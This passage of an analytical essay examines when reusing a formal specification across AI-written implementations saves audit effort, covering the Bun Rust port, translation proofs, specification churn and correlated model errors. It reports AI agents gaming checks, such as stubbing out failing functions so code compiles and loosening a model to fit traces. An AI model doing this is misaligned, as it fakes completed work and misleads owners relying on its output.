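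The largest documented AI translation also relied on tests. Bun is a widely used program for running and building JavaScript software. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude agents translated its 535,496 lines from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Sumner, who created Bun and now works at Anthropic, wanted to prevent the memory bugs that the team kept having to fix. Bun's tests were written in TypeScript rather than Zig, so the same tests could be run on both versions.

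At one stage, Sumner asked the agents to get every part of the program to compile. They replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, which compiled but didn't do what the original functions were meant to do. Sumner changed the instructions, and AI reviewers began to reject such workarounds.

The finished translation passed the entire test suite, which makes about a million individual checks. After the team adopted it, 19 faults turned up that the old version didn't have, according to Anthropic (2026), and the team has since fixed all of them. Nineteen is a small number for a program of this size, but the test suite still left some of the old behavior unchecked. The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's usual prices, and the new version is 2 to 5 percent faster and leaks much less memory.

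Akka, which sells a software framework, found a similar gap in its own translations. In *We Ported 65 OSS Projects With AI*, Akka counted a translation as complete only if it passed the original's tests. But in separate comparisons, the 32 translated applications gave the same answers as the originals in 96.8 percent of cases on average. Most of these translations covered a tenth or less of the original project.

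Proofs have done better on small programs. In *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026) had one AI model translate 519 C programs from VERT's benchmark and another try to prove each translation correct, meaning that the C program could also have done anything the Rust program can do. The agents proved 486 translations correct, at an average of 24 minutes and about $3 each.

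They also found three real errors, which all occur on extreme inputs or when memory runs out. One occurs only if a text has more than four billion characters. Hassnain had found defects in 48 of the 305 translations that VERT released, so newer models appear to translate such programs much more reliably.

However, the programs averaged only 13 lines. Each of the two main functions in a 312-line image compression library took 7 to 13 hours to prove. People also had to set limits on each program's inputs and examine 26 reported counterexamples, so γ was small but not zero.

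AI makes replacements more common. Anthropic reports that its developers moved ten packages to new languages in one month, each with tens to hundreds of thousands of lines. This is only weak evidence that owners will produce further implementations, because each package gained just one new version. In the earlier example, one port saved enough to cover a specification that cost 1.5 times as much as a code audit. A more expensive specification would need more ports to recover its cost, and few programs change language twice.

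### The old program as the specification

Hardly any of these translation projects began by writing a specification. Anthropic calls the old code "a great spec", and Ye and colleagues argue that matching an existing program defines the required behavior completely. An old program can be a specification in the sense used so far, because it is precise enough for a machine to check another program against it, and many different programs can produce the same results.

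If the owner has already audited the old program, it can serve as the reference, and the owner needs no separate specification. The total work is then 1 + (n − 1)γ, compared with 1 + (n − 1)d for reading the code.

Using the old program as the reference saves work from the second implementation onward, provided that checking a new version takes less effort than rereading the changes (γ < d). In the earlier example, a separate specification used for optimizations needed seven implementations before it saved as much work as it required. With the old program as the reference, the first optimized version already saves 0.09 of an audit. A long specification may therefore be unnecessary for ports and optimizations, which seemed to be the best reason to write one.

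But as with the lf-lean translations, each replacement then has to repeat the old program's mistakes. Hassnain counted one His2Trans translation as defective because the Rust code gave the right answer where the C code was wrong. That is correct if other software depends on the old answer, but not if the owner wants the bug fixed. Many old programs have also never been fully audited, and their owners trust them mainly because they have worked for years.

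The old program doesn't always determine an answer. The C language leaves the result of some operations undefined, such as adding 1 to the largest value an int can hold. Of the 26 counterexamples that Kim and colleagues examined, 23 were false alarms in which the compiled C program and the Rust program behaved differently, but the C language allowed both behaviors. The owner then has to decide whether the reference is the source code, which permits any result, or the compiled program, whose result users may depend on.

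In other cases, using the old program as the specification may be too strict. A program that sorts people by age might happen to list Ana before Ben when both are 40, and every replacement would then have to do the same. Ye and colleagues mention calculations with decimal fractions, where a faster method may harmlessly round the last digit differently. A written specification can allow both results. The owner could instead loosen the comparison with the old program, but deciding which differences are acceptable is already part of writing a specification.

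Proving that a new program is equivalent to an old one can also be impractical. AWS couldn't verify its Java code directly, and Ye and colleagues had to translate programs into Lean before proving anything. Those translations passed about 88 percent of the tests that the originals passed. The proofs show that a fast Lean program is equivalent to a slower one, but not that either is equivalent to the original.

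AWS used both kinds of reference: the old engine for testing, and a specification that the team extracted from it for proofs. Adding the specification took more work than comparing the two engines directly, but it gave the team a relatively short text that people could read and prove general statements about. After relying on the new engine for a month and finding no differences between the two engines, AWS switched the old one off.

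The old engine couldn't have remained the reference for long anyway, because it can't be used to determine what a policy with a new feature should mean. McLaughlin's example is adding "or" to the policy language so that customers can write shorter policies. AWS would have to extend the specification and prove that every existing policy still gives the same answer.

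## How often the specification itself must change

Making the authorization engine faster doesn't require changing AWS's specification, but adding a feature such as "or" does. Reuse is worthwhile only if enough new versions leave the specification unchanged to keep uσ + γ less than d.

### Three kinds of change

Changes to software can affect a specification in three ways:

- Behavior-preserving changes, such as ports, refactorings and optimizations, leave it as it was.
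- Bug fixes bring the code back into line with it.
- Changes of requirements alter it. They include new features and corrected intentions, where the program did what the specification required but the owner realizes that the requirement was wrong.

Suppose a shop's specification promises free shipping on orders of $50 or more. If the program charges for shipping on an order of exactly $50, a programmer can fix the code without changing the specification, so u is zero. But if the owner meant $50 after discounts and the specification says $50 before discounts, the program follows the specification, and someone has to correct the specification before anyone can fix the code. A customer would report either problem as a bug, so counting every bug fix as a change that leaves the specification alone underestimates u.

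Once someone has proved that a program conforms to its specification, ordinary bug fixes should become rare, and most of the remaining bugs will be mistakes in the specification. All seven mismatches in AWS's trials were specification mistakes.

### What counts of past changes show

For decades, textbooks have repeated figures from a 1978 survey by Lientz, Swanson and Tompkins, who asked 69 maintenance managers how their staff divided their time. The managers attributed 17.4 percent of the effort to correcting faults, 18.2 percent to adapting programs to new data, hardware or system software, and 60.3 percent to "perfective" work. The last figure doesn't help much in estimating u, because it combines enhancements for users, which change the specification, with recoding for efficiency, which doesn't.

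Schach, Jin and colleagues (2003), in *Determining the Distribution of Maintenance Categories*, doubted the managers' estimates. Only about half of the managers had said their answers rested on reasonably accurate data. Schach and colleagues classified actual changes to a commercial real-time program, the Linux kernel and the GCC compilers, and found that 53 to 57 percent were corrective, depending on how they counted. But they counted changes, while the survey asked about effort. Compilers may also need unusually few changes of requirements, since published language standards determine much of what a compiler must do.

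More recent data cover pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) reports the purposes of 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents submitted to popular projects by August 2025. For *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), Watanabe, Li and colleagues read and labeled 213 accepted pull requests written with Claude Code and 221 that developers in the same projects wrote without it.

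| Purpose | Five agents, all submitted | Claude Code, accepted | People, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| New feature | 43.0% | 26.8% | 27.6% |
| Bug fix | 24.1% | 31.0% | 30.8% |
| Refactoring | 6.8% | 24.9% | 14.9% |
| Performance | 1.0% | 5.2% | 1.4% |

The first column isn't directly comparable with the other two, because Rahman and colleagues counted each pull request once, while Watanabe and colleagues allowed several labels per pull request. About 40 percent of the Claude Code pull requests had more than one purpose, compared with 12 percent of the human ones, which may explain part of the difference in refactoring. In *AgentPack* (2025), a collection of 1.8 million code changes made with three agents, new features are the most common purpose and performance work the rarest, as in the larger dataset.

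None of these datasets has a category for ports, the kind of change where an existing specification saves the most work. Even if one did, a count would understate their importance, because it gives a port of an entire program the same weight as a one-line fix.

The labels also don't show how much of a specification each feature would change, so they don't measure u, but we can combine them with the earlier example. Of the 25,184 pull requests that Rahman and colleagues count as features, fixes, refactorings or performance work, 57 percent are features. Suppose each feature takes 0.12 of an audit in specification work and the other changes take none. Suppose also that each change would take 0.1 of an audit to reread and takes 0.01 to check. The average saving is then 0.02 of an audit per change, and the specification breaks even at the twenty-sixth implementation. If a quarter of the fixes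 are corrections to the specification and each takes as much specification work as a feature, it breaks even at the forty-sixth. If three quarters or more of all changes take that much specification work, it never breaks even.

This is probably too favorable to the specification, because most pull requests affect far less than a tenth of a program. The effort of rereading them would be less than 0.1, while the effort of a conformance check might not fall as much.

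### How often people revise what they have written

Some programs contain small pieces of specification, called contracts, that researchers can follow from one version to the next. Contracts are conditions that the computer can test while the program runs. A precondition must be true when the program calls a function, and a postcondition must be true when the function finishes. For example, a function that adds a measurement to a list might have the precondition that the measurement isn't already in the list and the postcondition that the list isn't empty.

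*Contracts in Practice* (Estler, Furia and colleagues, 2012) examined 7,700 revisions of 21 projects that used contracts. In every project, revisions changed a function's code without changing its contract more often than they changed both. The difference was smaller, but still statistically significant, among functions that had contracts. This is the most direct evidence that specifications change less often than code.

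But most of these contracts specify very little. In the C# projects, for example, 80 to 96 percent of preconditions included a check that some value wasn't missing. A condition like this can stay the same through almost any change to the function. The number of functions with contracts also grew roughly in step with the total number of functions, so although old contracts rarely changed, developers kept writing new ones, and u includes that work.

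In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (Farchi, 2026), an AI system wrote a 106-line program for transferring money between accounts. One requirement was that a transfer must leave the total amount of money unchanged. When Farchi added transfers scheduled for a future date, the program grew to 265 lines, but this requirement and its proof stayed the same. A program that ignored every scheduled transfer would also meet the requirement, so the rest of the specification had to grow to say how the program stores a scheduled transfer and when it carries one out. General rules may therefore rarely need to change, but a specification complete enough to replace reading the code will change more often.

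Specifications written for coding agents are longer and less formal than contracts. For *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied 266 active repositories and interviewed 21 practitioners. They estimate that 82 percent of the specifications describe new features. In the recorded histories, 81.5 percent of the files never changed after being added.

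That second figure doesn't mean requirements were stable, because many teams write a new file for each change instead of revising an old one. OpenSpec, the tool behind more than three quarters of the files, also moves completed changes to an archive, and the histories Agarwal and colleagues retrieved don't follow a file when it moves. The OpenSpec repositories contained 19,067 archived changes and 6,644 descriptions of what the software currently does, or almost three changes for each description.

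A specification may also stay the same because nobody maintains it. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) reports that students working with coding agents edited only 12 percent of their specifications after they began to implement them. Several of Agarwal and colleagues' interviewees described changing the code without updating the specification. This saves the owner work, but the specification no longer describes the program and can't safely be used to generate the next one.

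How people write a specification also affects how often it must change. Agarwal and colleagues found that 78 percent of specifications included details of how to build the software, and three quarters of those named particular classes, functions, file paths, data structures or library versions. If a programmer renames a class that the specification mentions, the specification becomes wrong even though the program behaves as before. Programmers can refactor without updating the specification only if it describes behavior alone.

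### Fixed problems and changing surroundings

In 1980, the computer scientist Meir Lehman proposed a distinction that helps predict which specifications will last. Some programs solve a problem that a specification defines completely, such as sorting a list. Others are part of a human activity, such as running a warehouse, and Lehman argued that these become steadily less useful unless people keep adapting them as the activity changes. The program itself can cause some of that change. For example, customers who can return goods to a shop online may then want to track their returns.

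Lehman also had an intermediate category for programs that can only approximate a solution. The rules of chess are exact, but no program can examine every possible game, so programmers keep looking for better approximations. What counts as a good enough player changes even though the specification of a legal move stays the same.

A codec, a program that compresses and restores sound or pictures, solves a nearly fixed problem. A decoder for the lossless audio format FLAC must reproduce the original recording exactly. Programmers can write a faster decoder for each new processor under the same specification, and they have a strong reason to leave the format alone because people expect their old files to keep playing.

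A tax calculator has to follow the law, which legislators may change every year. But many of the changes affect only numbers. With a rate of 10 percent up to a threshold T and 20 percent above it, the tax on an income x is

tax(x) = 0.10 × min(x, T) + 0.20 × max(x − T, 0).

If T is $10,000, someone who earns $30,000 owes $5,000. If legislators raise T to $12,000, the tax falls to $4,800, and only one number in the specification has to change. A new credit for childcare would take more work, because someone would have to specify who qualifies and how the credit combines with existing ones. The specification could therefore change very little in most years and a lot in a year of major reform.

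A shopping site is much harder to specify for the long term. Its owner may change the promotions every week and redesign the checkout whenever sales fall, and no one can specify in advance which page customers will like best. But some rules might last for years, such as that the site should never charge a customer twice for one order, and that the total should always equal the price of the goods after discounts, plus tax and shipping.

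Lehman's distinction therefore seems more useful for parts of programs than for whole programs. The shop's owner could write a detailed specification for payments and reuse it through many redesigns, without attempting one for the home page. The music player around a FLAC decoder may also change as often as any other app.

### Specifications that have to keep up

Arm's processor specification is in between. Reid writes that Arm regularly releases extensions and corrections, most of which are backward compatible, so existing programs still work as before. But some revisions remove instructions, add restrictions or change what an instruction does. A proof about a program that relies on the 2007 version of the architecture may not hold for the 2013 version. Reid doesn't say what share of the text changes each year, so we can't calculate u. Whatever the share, the effort behind each revision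 is spread across many companies and processor designs.

Several teams independently write the client programs that people run to take part in Ethereum, a network that keeps a shared ledger of transactions. The clients must agree on which transactions are valid, or the ledger could split into conflicting versions. Each upgrade therefore sets a time when new rules take effect, and every client must implement them by then. Four major upgrades took effect between September 2022 and May 2025.

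Ethereum's specification does change, but each revision serves every client. In the earlier example, a feature that took too much work to justify for one program saved work as soon as two programs needed it. Ethereum's specification also keeps its old rules, because a client that rechecks the ledger from the beginning has to apply them to old transactions.

AWS faces a similar task with Cedar, an open-source language for access policies that is separate from the authorization engine described earlier. Shah's *A Lean Formalization of Cedar* explains that AWS keeps a formal model of the language beside the program that customers use. Engineers prove properties of the model and use differential testing to compare it with the production program. Anyone who adds an operator to the language must also add it to the model, or the model can't predict what policies with that operator should do.

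Cedar's specification has also changed for a reason unrelated to new features. The original model was in Dafny, whose automatic proofs didn't suit some properties AWS wanted to prove, so Shah rewrote it in Lean. During the rewrite, the team also made the validator, which checks policies for type errors before they are used, simpler and stricter. Its specification shrank from 1,109 lines to 460. The specification of the rest of the language shrank from 1,687 lines to 936, although the Lean version also needed 738 lines of general definitions, including some for sets, which are built into Dafny. The Lean version was shorter overall, but much of the specification had to be written a second time.

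MongoDB, a database company, uses the language TLA+ to model some of its most difficult algorithms. A TLA+ model describes the possible states of a system and the steps between them, so that a computer can search for a sequence of steps that leads to an error. The company's engineers change both the models and the code over time, and they worried that the two would stop matching. Davis's *Conformance Checking at MongoDB* describes two experiments in 2020 to test whether they still matched.

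In one experiment, which used trace-checking, engineers recorded what a running database server did and had a program check whether the model allowed that sequence of events. This failed, and Plushcap, which summarizes company blogs, attributes the difficulty to differences between the model and the server. The other experiment generated tests from a model of the rules that mobile devices use to merge conflicting edits. The tests covered the code thoroughly and found a bug.

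Hirschhorn and Schvimer (2020), who worked with Davis, point out that such tests could also keep several implementations of one specification consistent with each other. The difficulty with the server suggests that this is much easier if people write the specification with conformance checks in mind. A model meant only for studying a design can leave out much of what the real server does, and anyone who later wants to check the server against it must first add those details.

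### Ways to reduce the cost of change

The simplest way is to put values that change often in tables, as with the threshold in the tax formula. Arm did this with its system registers, which control a processor's settings. The specification for its application processors has 3,951 fields within these registers, and simple tables describe all but 68 of them. The tables mark 940 fields as reserved, so a future version may give them a purpose, and programs shouldn't depend on their current values. Arm can then extend the architecture without breaking programs that followed the rules. Someone still has to audit each change to confirm that the new number is right, but the table shows exactly which number to check.

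Another way is to divide the specification into modules so that a change affects only one of them. In Cedar, one module determines whether a request satisfies each policy, and another uses the results to allow or deny the request. Adding an operator for comparing dates would change the first module, but not the proof that a request is always denied if it satisfies a forbidding policy, because that proof depends only on which policies the request satisfies. Demirbas, of MongoDB, describes a later model of the company's database that separates the transaction protocol from storage, which allowed automatic conformance tests of the storage code.

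Modules help less when a new feature interacts with many old ones. One interviewee in Agarwal and colleagues' study said that even a small change might relate to ten other features.

As with code, people can also audit just the parts of a specification that changed, but a problem may lie in how the new text combines with the old. Agarwal and colleagues recommend that tools show revisions to the acceptance criteria, the conditions that finished software has to meet, as differences from the previous version. They also suggest keeping lasting requirements apart from instructions for a single change. Even then, a reviewer may have to look beyond the changed text. For example, new rules for scheduled transfers may look complete until the reviewer remembers that customers can close their accounts and notices that neither the old rules nor the new ones determine what happens to a transfer from a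 closed account.

A proof can rule out unintended changes to existing behavior. If the old and new specifications each determine a single answer, the owner can try to prove that

new(x) = old(x) for every input x that the old specification covered.

For the tax calculator, x could be any tax return for 2026 or earlier. If the proof succeeds, people need to audit only the rules for 2027. AWS planned this kind of proof for its policy language.

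When the owner wants to change an old answer, the proof needs an exception. In the shop example, the old rule gave free shipping if the price before discounts was at least $50, and the corrected rule uses the price after discounts. The two rules should agree on every order except those that cost at least $50 before discounts and less than $50 after. Proving this would confirm that the correction affects only the intended orders. People would still have to decide whether those orders should lose free shipping, but they wouldn't have to reread all the other shipping rules.

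A more drastic option is to keep less of the specification. An article published by O'Reilly argues that specifications should have an expiration date, because outdated plans confuse coding agents. It recommends deleting text that only restates what the code does, while keeping business reasons, safety constraints and the most important invariants. The specification would then need fewer changes, but someone who later wanted a new implementation would have to recover the deleted details from the old program. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) argues instead that the specification should be the stable text, from which agents can regenerate the code. An owner who expects several implementations has more reason to take this approach, but must also do the work of keeping the specification current.

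### Whether AI raises or lowers churn

AI systems can already do much of the work of revising specifications. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026) describes a major change to a program of 717,000 lines. An agent drafted a specification of the change, then repeatedly checked it against the code and corrected it, in sessions averaging 35 minutes. It made about 85 corrections before finding nothing more to fix in the fourteenth session. The number of files affected grew from 110 in the first draft to 160. This checking took little human effort, but the case shows how much revision the specification of a single change can need before implementation starts.

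In *Learnings from a No-Code Library*, Drew Breunig (2026) found that writing the code also exposes gaps in a specification. Breunig released a specification and about 750 tests, but no code, for a small library that turns dates into phrases such as "five hours ago". Users had their own agents write the code and soon reported problems, including a test that contradicted the specification's rounding rule.

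This sort of churn may decline with reuse, as it did over the versions of Hickey's drawing program. Estler and colleagues found that contracts often varied a lot early in a project and then became more stable. Because u is constant in the earlier formula, an owner who estimates it from the first few versions might be too pessimistic about later ones.

Breunig also built a tool called Plumb to keep the specification, tests and code in step. Whenever a programmer tries to commit a change, meaning to record it in the project's history, Plumb does the following:

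1. It examines the code changes and the programmer's conversations with the coding agent.
2. It lists the decisions that it finds there and blocks the commit until the programmer has approved, edited or rejected them.
3. It updates the specification to match the approved decisions, and reports requirements that have no test or no code.

This prevents people from putting off the update indefinitely, but they still have to review the decisions. Breunig notes that a quick fix may produce five decisions, and Breunig hadn't tested Plumb on a large project.

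*Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) automates more of the process. It used AI agents to write TLA+ models of 48 existing systems, including MongoDB. The agents also recorded what each system did and repaired the model when it didn't allow the recorded events. This kind of trace-checking had failed at MongoDB in 2020. Each run took about 1.4 to 9.9 hours, while the researchers had previously spent months writing similar models by hand. Specula found 249 bugs, 207 of them new. By the time of the paper, developers had confirmed 68 of the 89 bugs reported to them.

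At that speed, an owner could have agents build a new model for every release instead of maintaining the old one. This works well for finding bugs, because Specula tries to reproduce each suspected bug in the real program, so a mistake in the model usually just wastes computer time. If a new implementation had to follow the model, it could inherit the mistake. Someone would have to audit the model again after each release, and u might be close to 1.

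The agents also tended to loosen a model too much to make it fit the recorded events. In one system, a server had to replace part of its log, the list of changes it has received, when another server sent a conflicting version. An agent changed the model so that the server replaced that part even without a conflict. The model then allowed every recorded event, but also allowed a delayed message to erase changes the servers had already agreed were final. Specula caught the mistake by checking the model against a general rule that servers must never disagree about final changes.

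Such a rule has to come from somewhere other than the behavior being checked, because a specification derived only from the code can't show that the code is wrong. Suppose an agent derives a specification from the shop program that wrongly charges for shipping on orders of exactly $50. It may write that shipping is free only on orders over $50, and the faulty program will then conform.

Specula reduces this problem by having its agents cite evidence for each rule from documents, comments, tests, bug reports or earlier revisions. For MongoDB, the agents first considered the standard rule that a server should treat a change as final only after storing it durably. They then found in the revision history that MongoDB had deliberately relaxed this rule to respond faster, so they adopted a weaker one. This seems right given that record, but if nobody had recorded the reason, an agent might have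 trouble telling a deliberate compromise from a long-standing mistake.

AI could also increase churn by making features easier to add. The comparison by Watanabe and colleagues doesn't show this. Features made up about the same share of pull requests with Claude Code as without it, while refactoring was more common with it. But those pull requests date from early 2025, and the samples are small.

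If the mix of changes stays the same, a team that adds ten times as many features a year has to revise its specification ten times as often. The average per implementation, u, doesn't rise, but the amount people have to read each year does. Agarwal and colleagues' interviewees already found that specifications and code were growing beyond what they could review. Under that pressure, people may stop updating the specification. *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) warns that AI has made this more harmful, because an agent that follows an outdated specification can quickly write a lot of code that doesn't fit the rest of the program.

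## Mistakes and gaps that every implementation inherits

A specification can be up to date and still be wrong, and reuse copies its mistakes into every program. Suppose the shop's website, phone app and program for telephone orders all follow the mistaken rule that gives free shipping on orders of $50 before discounts. All three then give free shipping on the same orders that shouldn't qualify. They pass every conformance check because they follow the specification, and differential testing finds nothing because they agree on every order. If three programmers had each asked the owner about the rule, at least one might have understood it correctly, and the difference between the programs would have exposed the mistake.

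### Eggs in one basket

This is the danger behind Reid's warning about putting "all your eggs in one basket". Experienced engineers used to copy the manuals by hand, and they sometimes noticed mistakes as they did. Tools that automatically translate a shared specification save that labor, but they also mean that fewer experts read the text.

Reid's remedy is to write down separate properties that the specification ought to have, and then prove that it has them. For sorting, one such property is that the result is always as long as the input. The full specification implies this, but without the permutation condition the proof would fail, and whoever investigated would find the missing condition. AWS's 52 general statements about its policy language had the same purpose. But someone has to think of the right property, and a person who mistakenly believes that the $50 applies before discounts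 will write properties consistent with that belief.

Reuse also helps correct a specification, as it did at Arm, because more users find more errors. Reid describes how a team that can tolerate errors adopts an imperfect specification first and reports its mistakes. Fixing those makes the specification good enough for more demanding teams, who find different ones.

A small calculation shows how the two effects combine. Suppose each implementation has an independent chance q of exposing a certain mistake, and that the owner corrects every program once anyone finds it. With n implementations, the expected number of programs left with the mistake is

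n(1 − q)ⁿ.

If q is 10 percent, this is 0.9 for one implementation, 3.5 for ten and only 0.3 for fifty. If q is 1 percent, it is about 9 for ten implementations and 30 for fifty. Reuse therefore reduces the harm only if new implementations have a fair chance of exposing the mistake, as Arm's varied users do. Fifty programs that an AI system writes from the same text and checks against the same theorem may have almost no chance of exposing it.

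### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Engineers once hoped that N-version programming would protect against mistakes in individual programs. Separate teams write a program from the same specification, all the versions run on the same inputs, and the system uses the majority output. If each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, two or more will fail on only about three inputs in a million.

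In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The decision depends on 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

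Of the 27 programs, six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if failures had been independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed. About half of the faults involved more than one program.

Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the cosine hardly changes near zero degrees. At 0.05 degrees it is 0.9999996, which a comparison to six digits treats as 1. In another case, more than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that the angle can also be 180 degrees.

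Knight and Leveson attributed these faults to the programmers' limited knowledge of geometry and numerical methods. They didn't blame the specification, which people had already corrected while using it in an earlier experiment. They acknowledged that they would have missed a fault common to all 27 programs and the reference.

A program with either of these faults violates the specification, so a proof of conformance would have exposed both. Proofs can therefore remove much of the danger that Knight and Leveson measured, but not the danger of a mistake in the specification. According to Shape of Code, a blog about evidence in software engineering, people often suspect that the shared specification causes common mistakes, but no published study is known to have measured this.

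### Whether different AI models make different mistakes

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 23 AI models, five coding tools and three programming languages. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those never failed on the million inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs. If they had failed independently, the expected number would have been 115. Using different languages didn't prevent programs from failing together. In 146 pairs of programs in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

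The most common mistake, which many programs made, was to calculate the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 2.5, but a circle of radius 2 centered on (2, 0) also contains them. A program with this mistake would wrongly report that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 2.2.

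Ron and colleagues also calculated how often three programs would fail if they voted. The average fell from 387 failures per million inputs to 131, and the highest count from 10,469 to 419. Within each language, 419 is also the number of inputs on which at least two programs failed together, so voting seems to have removed the unusual mistakes and left the common one.

Clearer specifications might not prevent shared mistakes. For *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs in five languages for 224 programming-contest problems, each with a precise description and only one correct behavior. On average, 66 percent of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than chance would explain. On difficult inputs, such as the largest allowed values, the share was 72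 percent. Letting five programs vote raised the share of completely correct results from 88 to 91 percent, which was 44 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have given. When one model wrote all five programs, voting achieved only 24 percent of the possible improvement.

In this study, stronger models' failures were less similar to those of other models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite with multiple-choice questions, where more accurate models were more likely to share wrong answers. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the rate of matching wrong answers was 87 percent, and a vote among 15 models was right less often than the best single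 model (84.3 percent against 90.5). In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors in three models' forecasts had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a range the paper gives as typical for people of 0.1 to 0.3. The evidence about code is more relevant here, but the other results matter if an owner asks AI models to review a specification.

Choosing reviewers from different companies may help less than choosing accurate ones. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false statement. If they accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ (rho), the rate is

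p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two models each accept 20 percent of false statements. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4 percent. In one of the study's comparisons, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family, which would raise shared acceptance to 9.8 percent, and 0.26 for models from different families, which would raise it to 8.2 percent. Halving each model's error rate to 10 percent would reduce the same-family figure to 4.2 percent, with the correlation still at 0.36. In the study's measurements, using different families reduced shared acceptance from 9.8 to 8.9 percent with one method of reading the models' internal states, and raised it from 8.4 to 8.9 percent with another.

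Zietsman's test with aircraft fuel reserves shows how such an error could enter a specification. In all five attempts, Claude asserted that the swapped figures were the official rule. If one model made this error when drafting the specification and another made the same error when reviewing it, every program written from that specification could have the wrong reserves.

### A compression theorem that doesn't require compression

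A specification can also be correct as far as it goes and leave out something important. In 2026, an AI system converted zlib, a widely used compression library written in C, to Lean. Pant (2026), in *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs*, describes about a week of work and 32,000 lines of proof. According to Lean's developers, the new version passed the library's test suite, and the AI system proved this theorem for all data, every compression level and every size limit:

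decompress(compress(data, level), limit) = data, if the data is no larger than the limit.

An earlier version, which de Moura presented in May 2026, covered only data smaller than one gibibyte, or about 1.07 billion bytes.

This guarantee is valuable because a compression program that damages files is worse than none. But a program that saves no space can also satisfy the theorem. If its compress and decompress functions both return the data unchanged, compressing and then decompressing a file gives back the original, and the proof takes about a line.

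The AI-written library does compress data, presumably because the AI system was converting a program that already did. A later AI system given only the theorem could write a program that compresses nothing and still pass. That program is by far the easiest to verify, and agents have sometimes passed checks without doing the intended task, as with the empty functions in the Bun translation. Tests that measured output size or opened existing compressed files would reject such a program, but the owner would have to keep those tests as part of the specification.

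It isn't obvious how to add the missing requirement. The specification can't demand that every output be smaller than its input, because no program can do that without losing data. There are 2ⁿ possible files of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones, so at least two of the originals would have the same compressed version, and a decompressor couldn't restore both. The owner could instead require that the output never be longer than that of a simple method, such as replacing each run of repeated characters with one character and a count. This would rule out the program that compresses nothing, but a program that used only the simple method would pass, even though it compressed ordinary text much less than zlib does. To match zlib's compression, the owner would probably also have to limit the compressed sizes of a collection of typical files.

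The same gap appears in de Moura's *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (2026), which describes a small programming language that ten AI agents built in a weekend. Each of the language's five optimizations has a proof that an optimized program gives the same result as the original, but an optimizer that changes nothing would also satisfy those theorems.

Other gaps are in the parts of a program that no theorem covers. *Formally Verified Code* (Bowne and Spindler, 2026) reports that someone used Claude to fuzz the Lean compression library, which means running it on automatically generated inputs. In 105 million runs, this found two bugs, both outside the verified code.

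In all these cases, the first implementation may behave well in ways the specification never required, so a replacement may lack that behavior. People rarely write requirements for things that have never gone wrong, so the owner may not notice the omission until the second version.

### Speed, old habits and stored data

Speed and memory use are easy to leave out of a specification because they aren't part of the program's output. AWS's specification of wildcard matching is a recursive definition that can run as a program, so an agent could return it unchanged as the next version of the engine. It would conform to the specification, but some patterns would take hundreds of billions of steps. To prevent this, the owner could time each new version on difficult patterns, or specify a maximum number of steps and have the agent prove that the program stays within it.

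The size limit in the compression theorem is a similar case. Such limits protect computers from small malicious files that expand until they fill the memory. But the theorem covers only data that fits within the limit. It doesn't require the program to stop when the data is too large, so a replacement that ignored the limit would still satisfy the theorem.

Users may also rely on behavior of the old program that the specification doesn't require. Suppose a company records a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, for each compressed file so that it can detect tampering. A new compressor may turn the same data into a different but equally valid file. The new file's checksum would then differ from the recorded one, causing a false alarm.

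Reid recommends clearly marking which behavior a specification leaves open, because it is very easy to leave more open than intended. Tools can then warn about unmarked gaps. The owner of the compression library could mark the exact output bytes as open, which would at least tell users not to depend on them. Marking works only for gaps that a person or tool can recognize, and it doesn't help users who never read the specification.

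The third omission, stored data, can do the most lasting damage. Suppose version 1 of a calendar program writes 3 April as 03/04, with the day first, and version 2 writes the month first. Each version correctly reads whatever it has written itself, so each satisfies a requirement like the one for zlib. But version 2 will read the old entry as 4 March. There is no error message, and if the program saves the entry again, the mistake becomes permanent. Fowler's rule that decoding must reverse encoding, whatever the data format, has this same gap. What the owner needs is

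read₂(write₁(x)) = x for every x that version 1 could store.

If users might go back to version 1, perhaps because version 2 has a bug, the owner also needs the reverse.

The simplest solution is to put the storage format in the specification, so that every implementation has to read and write the same files. This makes the specification longer and prevents a new version from choosing a better format. The alternative is a program that converts the old data, but it needs its own specification and has to run on data that may be irreplaceable. Di Santi suggests basing migrations on the differences between versions of the specification, but the experiment didn't test this.

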